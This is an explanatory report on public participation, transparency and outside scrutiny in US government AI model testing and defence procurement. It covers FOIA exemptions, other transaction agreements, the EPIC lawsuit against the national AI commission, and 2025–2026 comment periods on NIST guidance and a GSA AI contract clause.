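# Public participation and outside scrutiny in US government AI model evaluation and defence procurement

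## How outsiders can see and influence federal AI work

The United States government tests and buys advanced AI models. Testing, or model evaluation, means finding out what a model can do, how it behaves and what risks it carries. Federal staff do some of this testing before a developer releases a model to customers. The most controversial purchases have been the military's chatbots for office work, tools for analysing intelligence and software that helps plan operations.

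Government AI model evaluation and defence procurement both rely largely on agreements between an agency and a company. Outsiders who want to read or influence these agreements have to use general laws about rulemaking, records, advisory committees, audits and contracts. Congress passed most of those laws between the 1940s and the 1980s, and wrote none of them with AI in mind.

Four offices come up repeatedly. The testing centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency and also helps protect sensitive government systems. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, advises the president on cybersecurity. The Pentagon's Chief Digital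 and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI into the armed forces, partly by signing agreements with AI developers. The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

### Being asked, being told and having someone check

People arguing about openness in government tend to conflate public participation, transparency and outside scrutiny. Public participation means an agency asks members of the public, or groups outside government and its suppliers, for their views before it decides. Transparency means people can find out what the agency did, whether or not it asked them first. Outside scrutiny means examination by someone who neither runs the programme nor profits from it, such as a court, an auditor, a journalist or an independent evaluator.

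An agency can be open to outsiders in some ways and closed in others. It might collect a thousand comments on a testing plan but never release a test result, or release results that nobody outside can reproduce. An inspector general might audit a classified programme in detail while the public learns only that the audit took place.

### Ways to be consulted

The public's strongest right to be consulted comes from the notice-and-comment procedure in the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Before making a binding rule, an agency must normally publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that gives its legal authority and either the substance of the proposed rule or the issues involved. Interested people can then submit data, views or arguments. The agency must consider them and, when it issues the rule, explain the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have read this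 as requiring agencies to answer significant comments.

Very little federal AI work has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The U.S. Code's *Rule making* section, as of November 2026, excludes anything involving a military or foreign affairs function, or relating to contracts, grants or an agency's own management. Agencies can also skip the notice for general statements of policy, which include most guidance, and when they find for good cause that public procedure is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Voluntary agreements with developers also fall outside the process because they are not rules.

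People inside government have criticized these exclusions for more than fifty years. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress drop the exclusion for contracts and grants because rules on those subjects can seriously affect people outside government. In 1973 it said the military exclusion was broader than warranted, but Congress has kept both exclusions.

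An agency may still consult the public when it has no duty to. In September 2024, the Department of Defense published a proposed rule, *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), on a flexible kind of agreement that it often uses for new technology. Comments on such a rule can change the general terms on which officials make deals, but they don't give the public a say in a particular deal with a company.

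A request for information, which is a notice inviting anyone to send facts or opinions, requires much less of an agency. The agency does not have to respond to submissions, explain how it used them, or take any further action, and people whose submissions are ignored have no legal grounds for complaint.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to give it collective advice. The agency can ignore the advice, but it must announce the group's meetings, open them to the public, accept written statements and keep minutes. It may close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets. The Act doesn't cover committees made up entirely of federal employees or ordinary meetings between officials and one company.

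### The Freedom of Information Act

Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), without giving a reason. Agencies must also publish some records unprompted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, these include policy statements that have not appeared in the Federal Register, staff instructions that affect the public, and released records that people have requested three or more times. (The Congressional Research Service is Congress's own research staff.)

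Anyone who wants other records has to request them. The request must describe the records well enough for an employee who knows the subject to find them with reasonable effort. The agency must then run an adequate search, and it has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, or 30 in unusual circumstances. A federal appeals court in Washington has held that within that time the agency must at least indicate the scope of what it will produce and the exemptions it will claim. The agency can release the documents later. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue.

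FOIA requests are usually delayed. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the government's FOIA ombudsman, published figures for 25 large agencies in *Appendix B (The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report)* (2026). Between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, these agencies' full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 percent and their backlog rose by 27 percent, to about 325,000 requests. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, lost a quarter of its FOIA staff while its backlog grew by 40 percent. The Defense Department kept nearly all of its FOIA staff, but its backlog grew by 42 percent, to 30,476 requests.

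The Act reaches only records that an agency has. If a developer shows officials a test report on its own screen and keeps the file, there may be nothing to request. The Act also has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for AI:

- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Judges can review the classification but usually defer to the agency.
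- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such statute shields the activities of the NSA, whether or not they are classified. Another, the U.S. Code's *Research projects* section on Pentagon research agreements, shields a company's proposal for five years, along with the business plans and technical information that it submits in confidence.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Since a Supreme Court ruling of 2019 an agency no longer has to show that release would do the company substantial competitive harm. It is generally enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government on an assurance of privacy.
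- Exemption 5 covers internal documents that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and the drafts and recommendations that come before a decision. It does not normally cover the policy that an agency finally adopts.

Requesters can argue from the wording of these exemptions that some records fall outside them. The five-year protection under Exemption 3 lists proposals, plans and technical information, but not the signed agreement. Exemption 4 applies to information a company gave the government, so it is harder to use to withhold a score that federal testers produced themselves, unless the score would reveal something the company told them in confidence. When an exemption applies to part of a record, the agency must still release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

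A requester who goes to court has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. The Vaughn index, named after a 1973 appeals court case, reduces this disadvantage. In it, the agency lists each withheld record, describes it without revealing the contents, names the exemption and explains why it applies. For example, an entry might cover a three-page email of 9 March from the testing centre to a developer and claim Exemption 4 because the email describes an unannounced safeguard. The requester might accept that claim but contest the next, in which the agency calls forty pages of finished policy a draft. The judge decides the dispute and can read the contested pages in private.

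An index is useful even to a requester who then loses, because it usually shows that the records exist, when officials wrote them and who received them. Sometimes an agency avoids disclosing even that by refusing to confirm or deny that it has any such records.

Agencies rarely volunteer an index of withheld records before a lawsuit, though requesters do ask for one. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, did so in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which it sent to the Commerce Department and a White House office on 7 August. The group sought the unpublished federal framework for reviewing AI models before release, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. It also asked for expedited handling, and for a decision on that within ten calendar days.

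### Auditors, Congress and the courts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes on behalf of Congress, which sets most of its work through statutes and committee requests. Members of the public can send it tips but cannot order an audit. Most of its reports are public, but agencies can reject its recommendations. It is also slow. A review of Pentagon contracting that Congress requested began in April 2024 and came out in September 2025.

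Inspectors general work inside departments but report to Congress as well as to the department's head. They take complaints from anyone, including employees, and can subpoena documents. The secretary of defense may block an inquiry that involves certain intelligence or operational matters, but must then explain why to Congress.

Congressional committees have the widest powers. They can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses, demand classified briefings and attach conditions to funding. The majority decides whether to use these powers, since a single member usually cannot compel an answer. The public may learn nothing from a classified briefing, even if it satisfies the committee.

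Courts can order an agency to release a record or stop doing something unlawful, but only for a plaintiff with a concrete injury, and disliking a policy does not count as one. Injury is easy to show under FOIA, because being refused a record is itself the injury. In most other disputes over AI contracts, a company that has lost business can get before a judge much more easily than a civil liberties group can. The judge rules on whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, but would normally leave it to the agency to decide whether a safety test was any good.

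### Ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements

Federal purchasing has its own rules on openness, written largely with competing suppliers in mind. An agency must normally hold "full and open competition", in which every responsible supplier may bid. There are seven exceptions, which agencies use often. The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) reports that agencies awarded about $278 billion of the $793 billion they committed to contracts in fiscal year 2025, or 35 percent, without such competition. An agency that uses an exception must in most cases write a justification and post it online within 14 days of the award, or within 30 days if it cites urgency. Anyone can read the justification, except for trade secrets and other exempt material.

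A supplier that thinks the agency broke the rules can file a bid protest with the agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. A protest to the agency or GAO generally freezes the award until there is a decision, although the agency can override the freeze for urgent reasons. Filing with the court does not automatically freeze the award, so the protester has to win an injunction to stop it.

The public has no part in any of this, because only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest may protest. "No Bid, No Protest", by the law firm Pillsbury, describes how a federal appeals court applied that rule in August 2025 in a case brought by an AI company, Percipient.ai. Protesting has also become riskier for a supplier that already holds the work. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, such a supplier can lose up to 5 percent of what it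 earned during the freeze if GAO finds that its protest had no reasonable basis.

An other transaction agreement is a binding deal that is exempt from most of these rules. The Pentagon's main authority to use one for prototypes is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. Under that section, a prototype can be a pilot or a new military application of commercial technology, so a chatbot already on sale to the public can qualify. Spending through these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for purchases on the department's software track. The CDAO's July 2025 agreement with the AI company Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, was one of them, as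 the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

These agreements carry a weaker duty to hold competitions, since the statute calls for competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable". A company that won its prototype agreement competitively and completed the prototype can receive the production award without further competition, even if the original call for proposals never mentioned a production award. Pentagon guidance is stricter. Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions* tells officials to give notice of a possible production award at the start. Congress has since expanded the options for awarding production work without further competition. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports that, under the 2026 defence act, a company that wins an openly competed call for commercial solutions is eligible for a sole-source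 production award, which can itself be an other transaction agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists solicitation, publication, competition and pricing among the requirements that do not apply, so officials need not post a justification. They must still report each award in the federal procurement database, where outsiders can look up who got the money and how much. The conditions on using the product are in the agreement, which nobody has to publish.

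Competitors also have a narrower right to protest other transaction agreements, though its limits are unsettled. GAO will generally hear a pre-award complaint that the Pentagon should not have used such an agreement, but not a complaint about who won. The Court of Federal Claims takes cases with a link to an actual or proposed purchase, and its judges disagree about what that means. In a 2025 protest by Raytheon, the judge asked whether the agreement was meant to give the government a direct benefit in products or services. In *Telesto*, also in 2025, the judge held that a company could challenge the initial choice of an other transaction agreement, and perhaps the later production award, with an "effective jurisdictional blackout" in between. Solosky and McCarty (2025), in *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)*, advise suppliers to work out the link to a purchase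 before filing.

Audit access has gaps that are likely to affect AI companies. An agreement worth more than $5 million must include a clause that lets GAO examine the company's records. The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which could easily describe a firm new to federal work. The contracting office can also waive the clause in the public interest if it notifies Congress and GAO beforehand. Where the clause applies, it expires three years after final payment.

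The Pentagon says it needs these agreements because good technology companies will not accept federal accounting systems and standard clauses, and companies have told GAO the same. GAO has also warned that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. Of the 18 weapon programmes it examined, ten planned to return to ordinary contracts for production, and officials said those contracts give them a better view of costs, which suggests that the risk is real. The sample was small, hand-picked and made up of missiles and satellites, and software may turn out differently.

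### Two invented cases

Suppose the testing centre signs a voluntary agreement with a developer, involving no payment, to examine an unreleased model's hacking ability. In the same month, the CDAO signs a two-year other transaction agreement, with a ceiling of $200 million, for a prototype chatbot that will summarise documents for military staff.

| Channel | The testing agreement | The chatbot purchase |
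|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment | Does not apply: a voluntary agreement is not a rule | Does not apply: contracts and military functions are excluded |
| Request for information | Only if the centre chooses to issue one | Only if the Pentagon chooses to issue one |
| Open advisory meetings | Only if an advisory committee takes up the subject | The same, and classified sessions can close |
| FOIA | Applies; expect Exemption 4 for the developer's technical details, 5 for drafts and 1 for classified tests | Applies; expect Exemption 4 for prices and perhaps 3 for the company's proposal |
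| Bid protest | Does not apply: the government is buying nothing | Open to a rival supplier only, and probably only over the choice of agreement |
| GAO | Can examine the centre's records, usually at Congress's request | Can also examine the company's records, if the agreement has the audit clause |
| Inspector general | Commerce Department's | Defense Department's |
| Congress | Can ask questions, but gets no automatic notice | Gets no advance notice below $500 million; must hear of a follow-on production award above $100 million |
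| Courts | A FOIA suit, or a plaintiff with a concrete injury | The same, plus the supplier itself if a dispute arises |

Nothing in the table requires either office to consult outsiders before it signs. After that, the main difficulty is time. A civil liberties group that wants to know whether the military may run Americans' private messages through the chatbot might learn of the deal from the procurement database. If it then files a FOIA request, it joins a backlog of about 30,000 requests at the Defense Department. If it sues, it may eventually get an index showing that the terms of use exist and that the Pentagon regards them as the company's confidential information. If a congressional committee asks GAO for an audit instead, the audit could take a year and a half, and the prototype would then have about six months left.

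## The Pentagon's AI principles and the national AI commission, 2018 to 2021

In July 2018 the Pentagon decided to draw up ethical principles for its use of AI, and it chose to consult the public although no law required it to. It gave the work to the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers that normally had to meet in public. A month later Congress created another advisory body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, to recommend AI policy for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired both. The commission met in private until a court ordered it to open its meetings.

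### How the Defense Innovation Board consulted

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Inside Defense reported that employees at several technology companies still objected to working on AI for the military in October, when the board approved a plan for nine months of public meetings and expert roundtables.

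An appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* describes the board's consultations in detail. The board planned three rounds, each with a closed discussion among invited experts and a public session where anyone could address board members. People who could not attend could write in through the board's website. In the first round, at Harvard in January 2019, only the closed discussion took place. The board had to announce public meetings in the Federal Register, and a government shutdown had closed the Register's office.

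The Defense Innovation Board held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 March and at Stanford on 25 April. It scheduled two and a half hours for the first and three for the second, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee* (2019) and *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). The board published transcripts of both sessions, but its account of the process does not include attendance figures.

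The board spent far more time with experts and officials. It named 38 people who attended the closed discussions, and several more asked it to withhold their names. About a quarter of the 38 worked for companies. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The list also includes an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense says the board interviewed more than 100 people in all. An internal working group, drawn from about 25 organisations, met 13 times. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also joined a session to "cross-examine" the draft.

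The board recommended five principles:

- **Responsible:** people should exercise appropriate judgment, and remain responsible for how the Pentagon develops, deploys and uses AI and for the outcomes.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, in combat systems and others.
- **Traceable:** technical experts should have an appropriate understanding of the systems, with methods, data sources and documentation that can be audited.
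- **Reliable:** each system should have a well-defined domain of use, and the Pentagon should test its safety, security and robustness in that domain throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic control should be able to shut down a deployed system that escalates a conflict or otherwise behaves in unintended ways.

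The Defense Innovation Board's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2019) list the principles among several items for a vote at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The board of 16 technologists approved them, along with 12 recommendations for putting them into practice, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted edited versions of all five principles in February 2020. The board had asked the Pentagon to avoid bias that harmed people, but Esper's version committed it to "minimize" unintended bias. Esper's version also dropped the references to escalation and automatic shutdown. Neither version prohibited any particular use of AI, and the board wrote that it had not designed the principles to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities.

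The public sessions had no obvious effect on the text. The board credited the generals and senior officials with helping it refine the draft by pointing out operational problems it might cause. It also reviewed the public's comments, but in its account of the drafting it did not identify any change that resulted from them. Some comments would have been difficult to use. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019) for the October meeting, one person asked how the board could help with post-traumatic stress among soldiers and veterans, and another asked about Chinese investors gaining control of intellectual property.

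### EPIC sues the national commission

The commission had 15 members. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of them, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. By September 2019 it had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, without publishing notices, agendas or minutes.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit in Washington, had asked the Pentagon for the commission's records that February. The Pentagon declined to expedite the request and missed the deadline for a decision. On 11 September EPIC asked the commission itself for records and for access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did not otherwise respond, and EPIC sued on 27 September. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied on FOIA, the advisory committee law and the *Administrative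 Procedure Act*. In October Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate processing of the FOIA requests because EPIC had not shown that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

FOIA applies only to an "agency", and the government argued that the commission was not one. Its lawyers relied on a 1971 appeals court decision that treated a body as an agency if it had "substantial independent authority", and said the commission could only give advice. They also said that applying FOIA to a body made up mostly of congressional appointees would raise separation-of-powers problems.

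McFadden ruled for EPIC on 3 December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress had amended FOIA in 1974 to cover any "establishment in the executive branch", and it used essentially the same words when it created the commission. The same 2018 act created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied cyber defence, and expressly exempted it from FOIA. McFadden inferred that Congress knew how to exempt a commission and had not exempted this one. He said courts may use constitutional concerns to choose between possible readings of an ambiguous law, but this law was clear. He added that it would be "a much different case" if the commission were in the White House, where courts have exempted units whose only function is to advise the president.

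The commission released its first 105 pages of records in January 2020, and in March the court ordered it to process 800 pages a month. But FOIA gave EPIC access only to existing records, so to attend future meetings EPIC also had to win under the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

After failing to show that the commission was not an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Federal law has two definitions of "agency". The older one, in the *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers bodies with substantial independent authority, which McFadden judged mainly by whether they had investigative powers, such as subpoenas, and could make binding decisions.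 The wider definition, from 1974, applies only to FOIA. The commission could neither issue subpoenas nor bind anyone, so it was an agency only in the wider sense. The advisory committee law uses the older definition, so even if an agency in that sense could not be an advisory committee, the commission still could.

The AI commission also met the law's definition of an advisory committee, since Congress had created it by statute to make recommendations to the president. Congress had again exempted the Solarium commission but not the AI commission, and it did not add an exemption when it extended the AI commission's life in December 2019.

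The government also argued that FOIA and the advisory committee law conflicted, partly because FOIA lets an agency withhold internal drafts that an advisory committee would have to publish. McFadden pointed out that the advisory committee law already incorporates FOIA's exemptions. Finally, the government argued that the commissioners were "permanent part-time" federal employees, so the law's exception for all-government committees applied. He found that members of a temporary body were temporary employees, and that people with other jobs who met every other month were working intermittently. He cited an appeals court's warning that agencies could otherwise escape the law by hiring private citizens for a couple of days.

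EPIC lost its claims under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, which allows suits only against agencies in the older sense, but won through mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty. The commission now had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available without waiting for requests.

### What became public, and who had been in the room

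The commission had begun inviting written comments a few days before the second ruling. After the ruling it filed a charter as an advisory committee, its spokesperson told FedScoop, and scheduled its first public meeting for 20 July. In its notice, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) promised to post the meeting materials three business days ahead, pass written comments to the commissioners and publish them. The commissioners then voted unanimously on a live stream for a set of recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020).

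By February 2021 the commission had sent EPIC 14 batches of records, most of them with an index of redactions. They included papers from the closed working groups and an internal report on China that called mass surveillance a "killer application" for AI. An early 2019 briefing to the commission on best practices for advisory commissions contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. The records also included Schmidt's emails and showed that his ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, compared with about 12 for most. EPIC wanted to know why the commission's interim report had criticised Europe's main privacy law, but the email exchange it received about the relevant footnote had the names blacked out.

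The commission approved its final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021. In it, the commissioners recommended risk assessments for federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a task force to propose legal restrictions. They did not recommend any binding limits on the use of AI, which EPIC had asked for, and they declined to endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether public comments influenced the safeguards they did recommend.

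EPIC objected to whom the commission met as well as to its secrecy. In March 2020 it wrote that the commission had held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defence contractors and others before asking the public for its views. Four of the 15 commissioners worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which all had a commercial interest in selling cloud computing to the government. The same objection could be made to the Defense Innovation Board because of its members and chairman.

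The board answered that it had sought out experts with different levels of support for the Pentagon, "or lack thereof", and the list of participants supports this. But these participants had no vote, and the board noted that they did not necessarily endorse the result. In the commission's defence, members of Congress had picked most of the commissioners, and people who build AI know things about it that the government needs to hear. Their knowledge is a good reason to appoint them, but it also makes it more important that outsiders can see what they recommend and whether their employers would gain.

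### The boards and the principles since 2025

The Defense Innovation Board was still meeting in public in January 2024, when it received 77 written comments, according to a transcript (Defense Innovation Board, 2024). On 29 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to merge with the Defense Science Board, an older committee that had met in private. In the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Pentagon said it wanted to end an era of "indecisive overlapping groups". It did not say whether the new board would meet in public, and a spokesperson did not respond when a reporter asked, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

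So far the new board has followed the private model, scheduling three-day closed meetings for May and July 2026. According to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the May meeting would be closed because members would discuss a missile test site in the Pacific and officials could not separate the classified material from the rest. That is a plausible reason for closing that meeting, but it would not justify closing one on general AI policy.

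In July 2026 Hegseth also named 15 people, including the technology investor Marc Andreessen, to the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy (sUAS News, *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board*, 2026). In September he set up a Homeland Defense Board and made himself its chairman (Seck, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board*, 2026).

The five AI principles have lost much of their standing, although the Pentagon has not announced that it has withdrawn them. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon does not mention them and tells officials to put "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts, so that a supplier's policy cannot rule out a use that the law allows. One current official told Washington Technology that the point was to have the Pentagon, not companies, set the safeguards, and that who would write them was a separate question. A former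 official called policy documents "window dressing" and thought testing standards mattered much more. That is a fair criticism of the principles, which were always general. But in May 2025 the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees the armed services' testing by about half. The former official was not worried by that cut alone, since the services do the initial testing, but thought a decline in testing standards would be a problem.

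### How much the legal form matters

The commission was able to work openly. The government had argued in court that complying with both laws would be burdensome and wasteful, but the commission finished its report in the month Congress had set. It could also protect secrets by putting classified material in an annex, as Congress had allowed.

The law does much less to support openness at the Pentagon's own boards. The Defense Innovation Board's *Charter* (2020) and the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026) both describe a "discretionary" committee that the secretary sets up under the advisory committee law and can abolish. The older board met in public. The newer one closed its May meeting, though the Pentagon still had to announce the meeting, give a written reason for closing it and accept written statements from the public. Aerospace America reported that the Senate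 Armed Services Committee had proposed writing the new board into statute in a defence bill, which was stalled at the time. That would make the board harder to abolish, but would not in itself open its meetings.

EPIC had a stronger position because Congress had created the commission by statute without exempting it. The lawsuit would have failed if the 2018 act had included one more sentence exempting the commission, like those that exempted the Solarium commission.

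## What the government has opened to public comment since 2025

Since the start of 2025, federal agencies have asked for public comment on a national AI plan, guidance for testing AI models and a standard clause for AI contracts. The plan attracted by far the most comments, but the clause is a better test of whether comments have an effect. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that agencies across the government can use, published three versions of the clause in 2026, so anyone can compare what the GSA first proposed with what it kept.

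### The AI Action Plan

President Trump called for an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what it should include. The request for information closed on 15 March and drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and helped run the request. When the White House (2025) published the responses in April, it said it had sought views from academia, industry groups, companies, and state, local and tribal governments. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that about 93 percent of the responses came from individuals.

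The White House published the responses, so outsiders could study them. The Institute for Progress used AI to extract the recommendations and put them in a searchable database. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka used close reading and language-processing software to examine what technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society organisations had asked for. *AI in every home*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the comments with the priorities in the final plan, released in July.

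Such a comparison can show that a comment and the plan agreed, but not easily that the comment influenced the plan. Suppose a cloud company asked for faster permits for data centres and the White House then promised them. Officials may have taken up the company's idea, or the company may have asked for something it knew they already wanted. To tell which happened, a researcher would need earlier drafts of the plan or an official explanation of which comments had changed it. A request for information doesn't oblige an agency to provide either.

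The plan was also not binding, though IAPP points out that the three executive orders the White House released with it do bind federal agencies. One of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) that follow "unbiased AI principles". A year later, this order limited how far GSA could go in meeting objections to its contract clause.

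The plan did lead to more consultation on at least one subject. Following a direction in it, NIST held a workshop in May 2026 on handling AI incidents, such as cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from malfunctions. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency's report on participants' views identifies future work, including updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

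### Draft guidance on testing

The testing centre has regularly sought public comment on its draft guidance, under each of its names. As the US AI Safety Institute, it wrote guidelines to help developers prevent deliberate misuse of their models. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), it released a second draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March by email or through the government's online docket.

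In January 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, asked for public comment on the security of AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites or running code with little supervision. CAISI (2026) requested concrete examples and recommendations by 9 March and said the responses might inform its evaluations, testing methods and guidelines. Anthropic (2026), one of the respondents, called the request well timed. Like the technology companies represented on the national AI commission, Anthropic had expertise and a commercial interest in the outcome.

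In May the centre published an overview of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported wide agreement among commenters that agents present new security threats, that these threats are slowing adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. These are all forms of assistance, perhaps because the centre had asked what support the government could offer.

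The overview lets commenters check whether officials understood them, although it doesn't commit the centre to doing anything they suggested.

The centre's other consultation that spring was more technical. It concerned AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software gives to a model and then scores. Two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, for example because one let the model use a search tool or make several attempts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. It invited comments until 31 March.

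Outsiders with different interests replied. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent the centre their recent findings on the reliability of AI agents. An agent that usually succeeds may still fail unpredictably, and an average score can hide this. A coalition of civil rights and other groups responded in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The coalition praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

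NIST has run similar consultations on testing standards. In 2025 it published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and promised to consider comments received by 12 September when writing the first draft. It told commenters that their submissions would become part of the public record and that it might acknowledge significant contributions in the final product. In August 2026 it released a draft framework for matching evaluations to particular uses of AI and asked for comments by 6 October, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

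The newest draft as of early December 2026 is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The testing centre, now CAISSI, released it on 24 November, and the 90-day comment period runs until 22 February 2027. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST has begun using in place of "artificial intelligence". Uplift is how much access to a model changes what a person can do. The main concern is help with dangerous tasks, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer system.

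A typical uplift study gives one group of people access to a model and another group only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, then compares how well the groups do. The result depends heavily on whether researchers recruit novices or specialists, how long they give them, and which harmless task they substitute for the dangerous one. A study that gave novices one afternoon could miss help that would matter to a trained chemist working for months. If the substitute task were too easy, the model could look more dangerous than it is. Many of the people who know how to avoid these mistakes work outside government, so public comments could improve the evaluations.

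### Three versions of a contract clause

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies can order products and services on terms GSA has already negotiated. On 6 March 2026 it released a draft clause for AI purchases under these contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that GSA used its routine process for updating the Schedule, which gave people much less time to respond than notice-and-comment rulemaking would have. Comments were due by 20 March, and GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April.

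Two of the terms would have stopped suppliers from limiting what agencies did with their models. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to license their AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose", which closely resembled the "any lawful use" term at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It would also have barred the systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company that did not allow its chatbot to be used for surveillance, for example, could not have relied on that policy to turn down a lawful request from an agency. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models, but the draft did not specify what would happen if a model refused because of its training rather than a filter that the supplier could switch off.

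The draft also banned foreign AI, including components, and required suppliers to make "commercial efforts" to ensure their systems followed the unbiased AI principles. It let agencies test a supplier's system at any time with benchmarks they did not have to disclose.

Businesses objected to much of this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* (2026) that the clause might limit competition and raise the government's costs. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argued in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that some of the faults were technical and fixable, while others came from "deeper conceptual confusions". It thought the draft would undermine the president's own AI policy. EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and others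 wrote a joint response, which EFF posted as *GSAR 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

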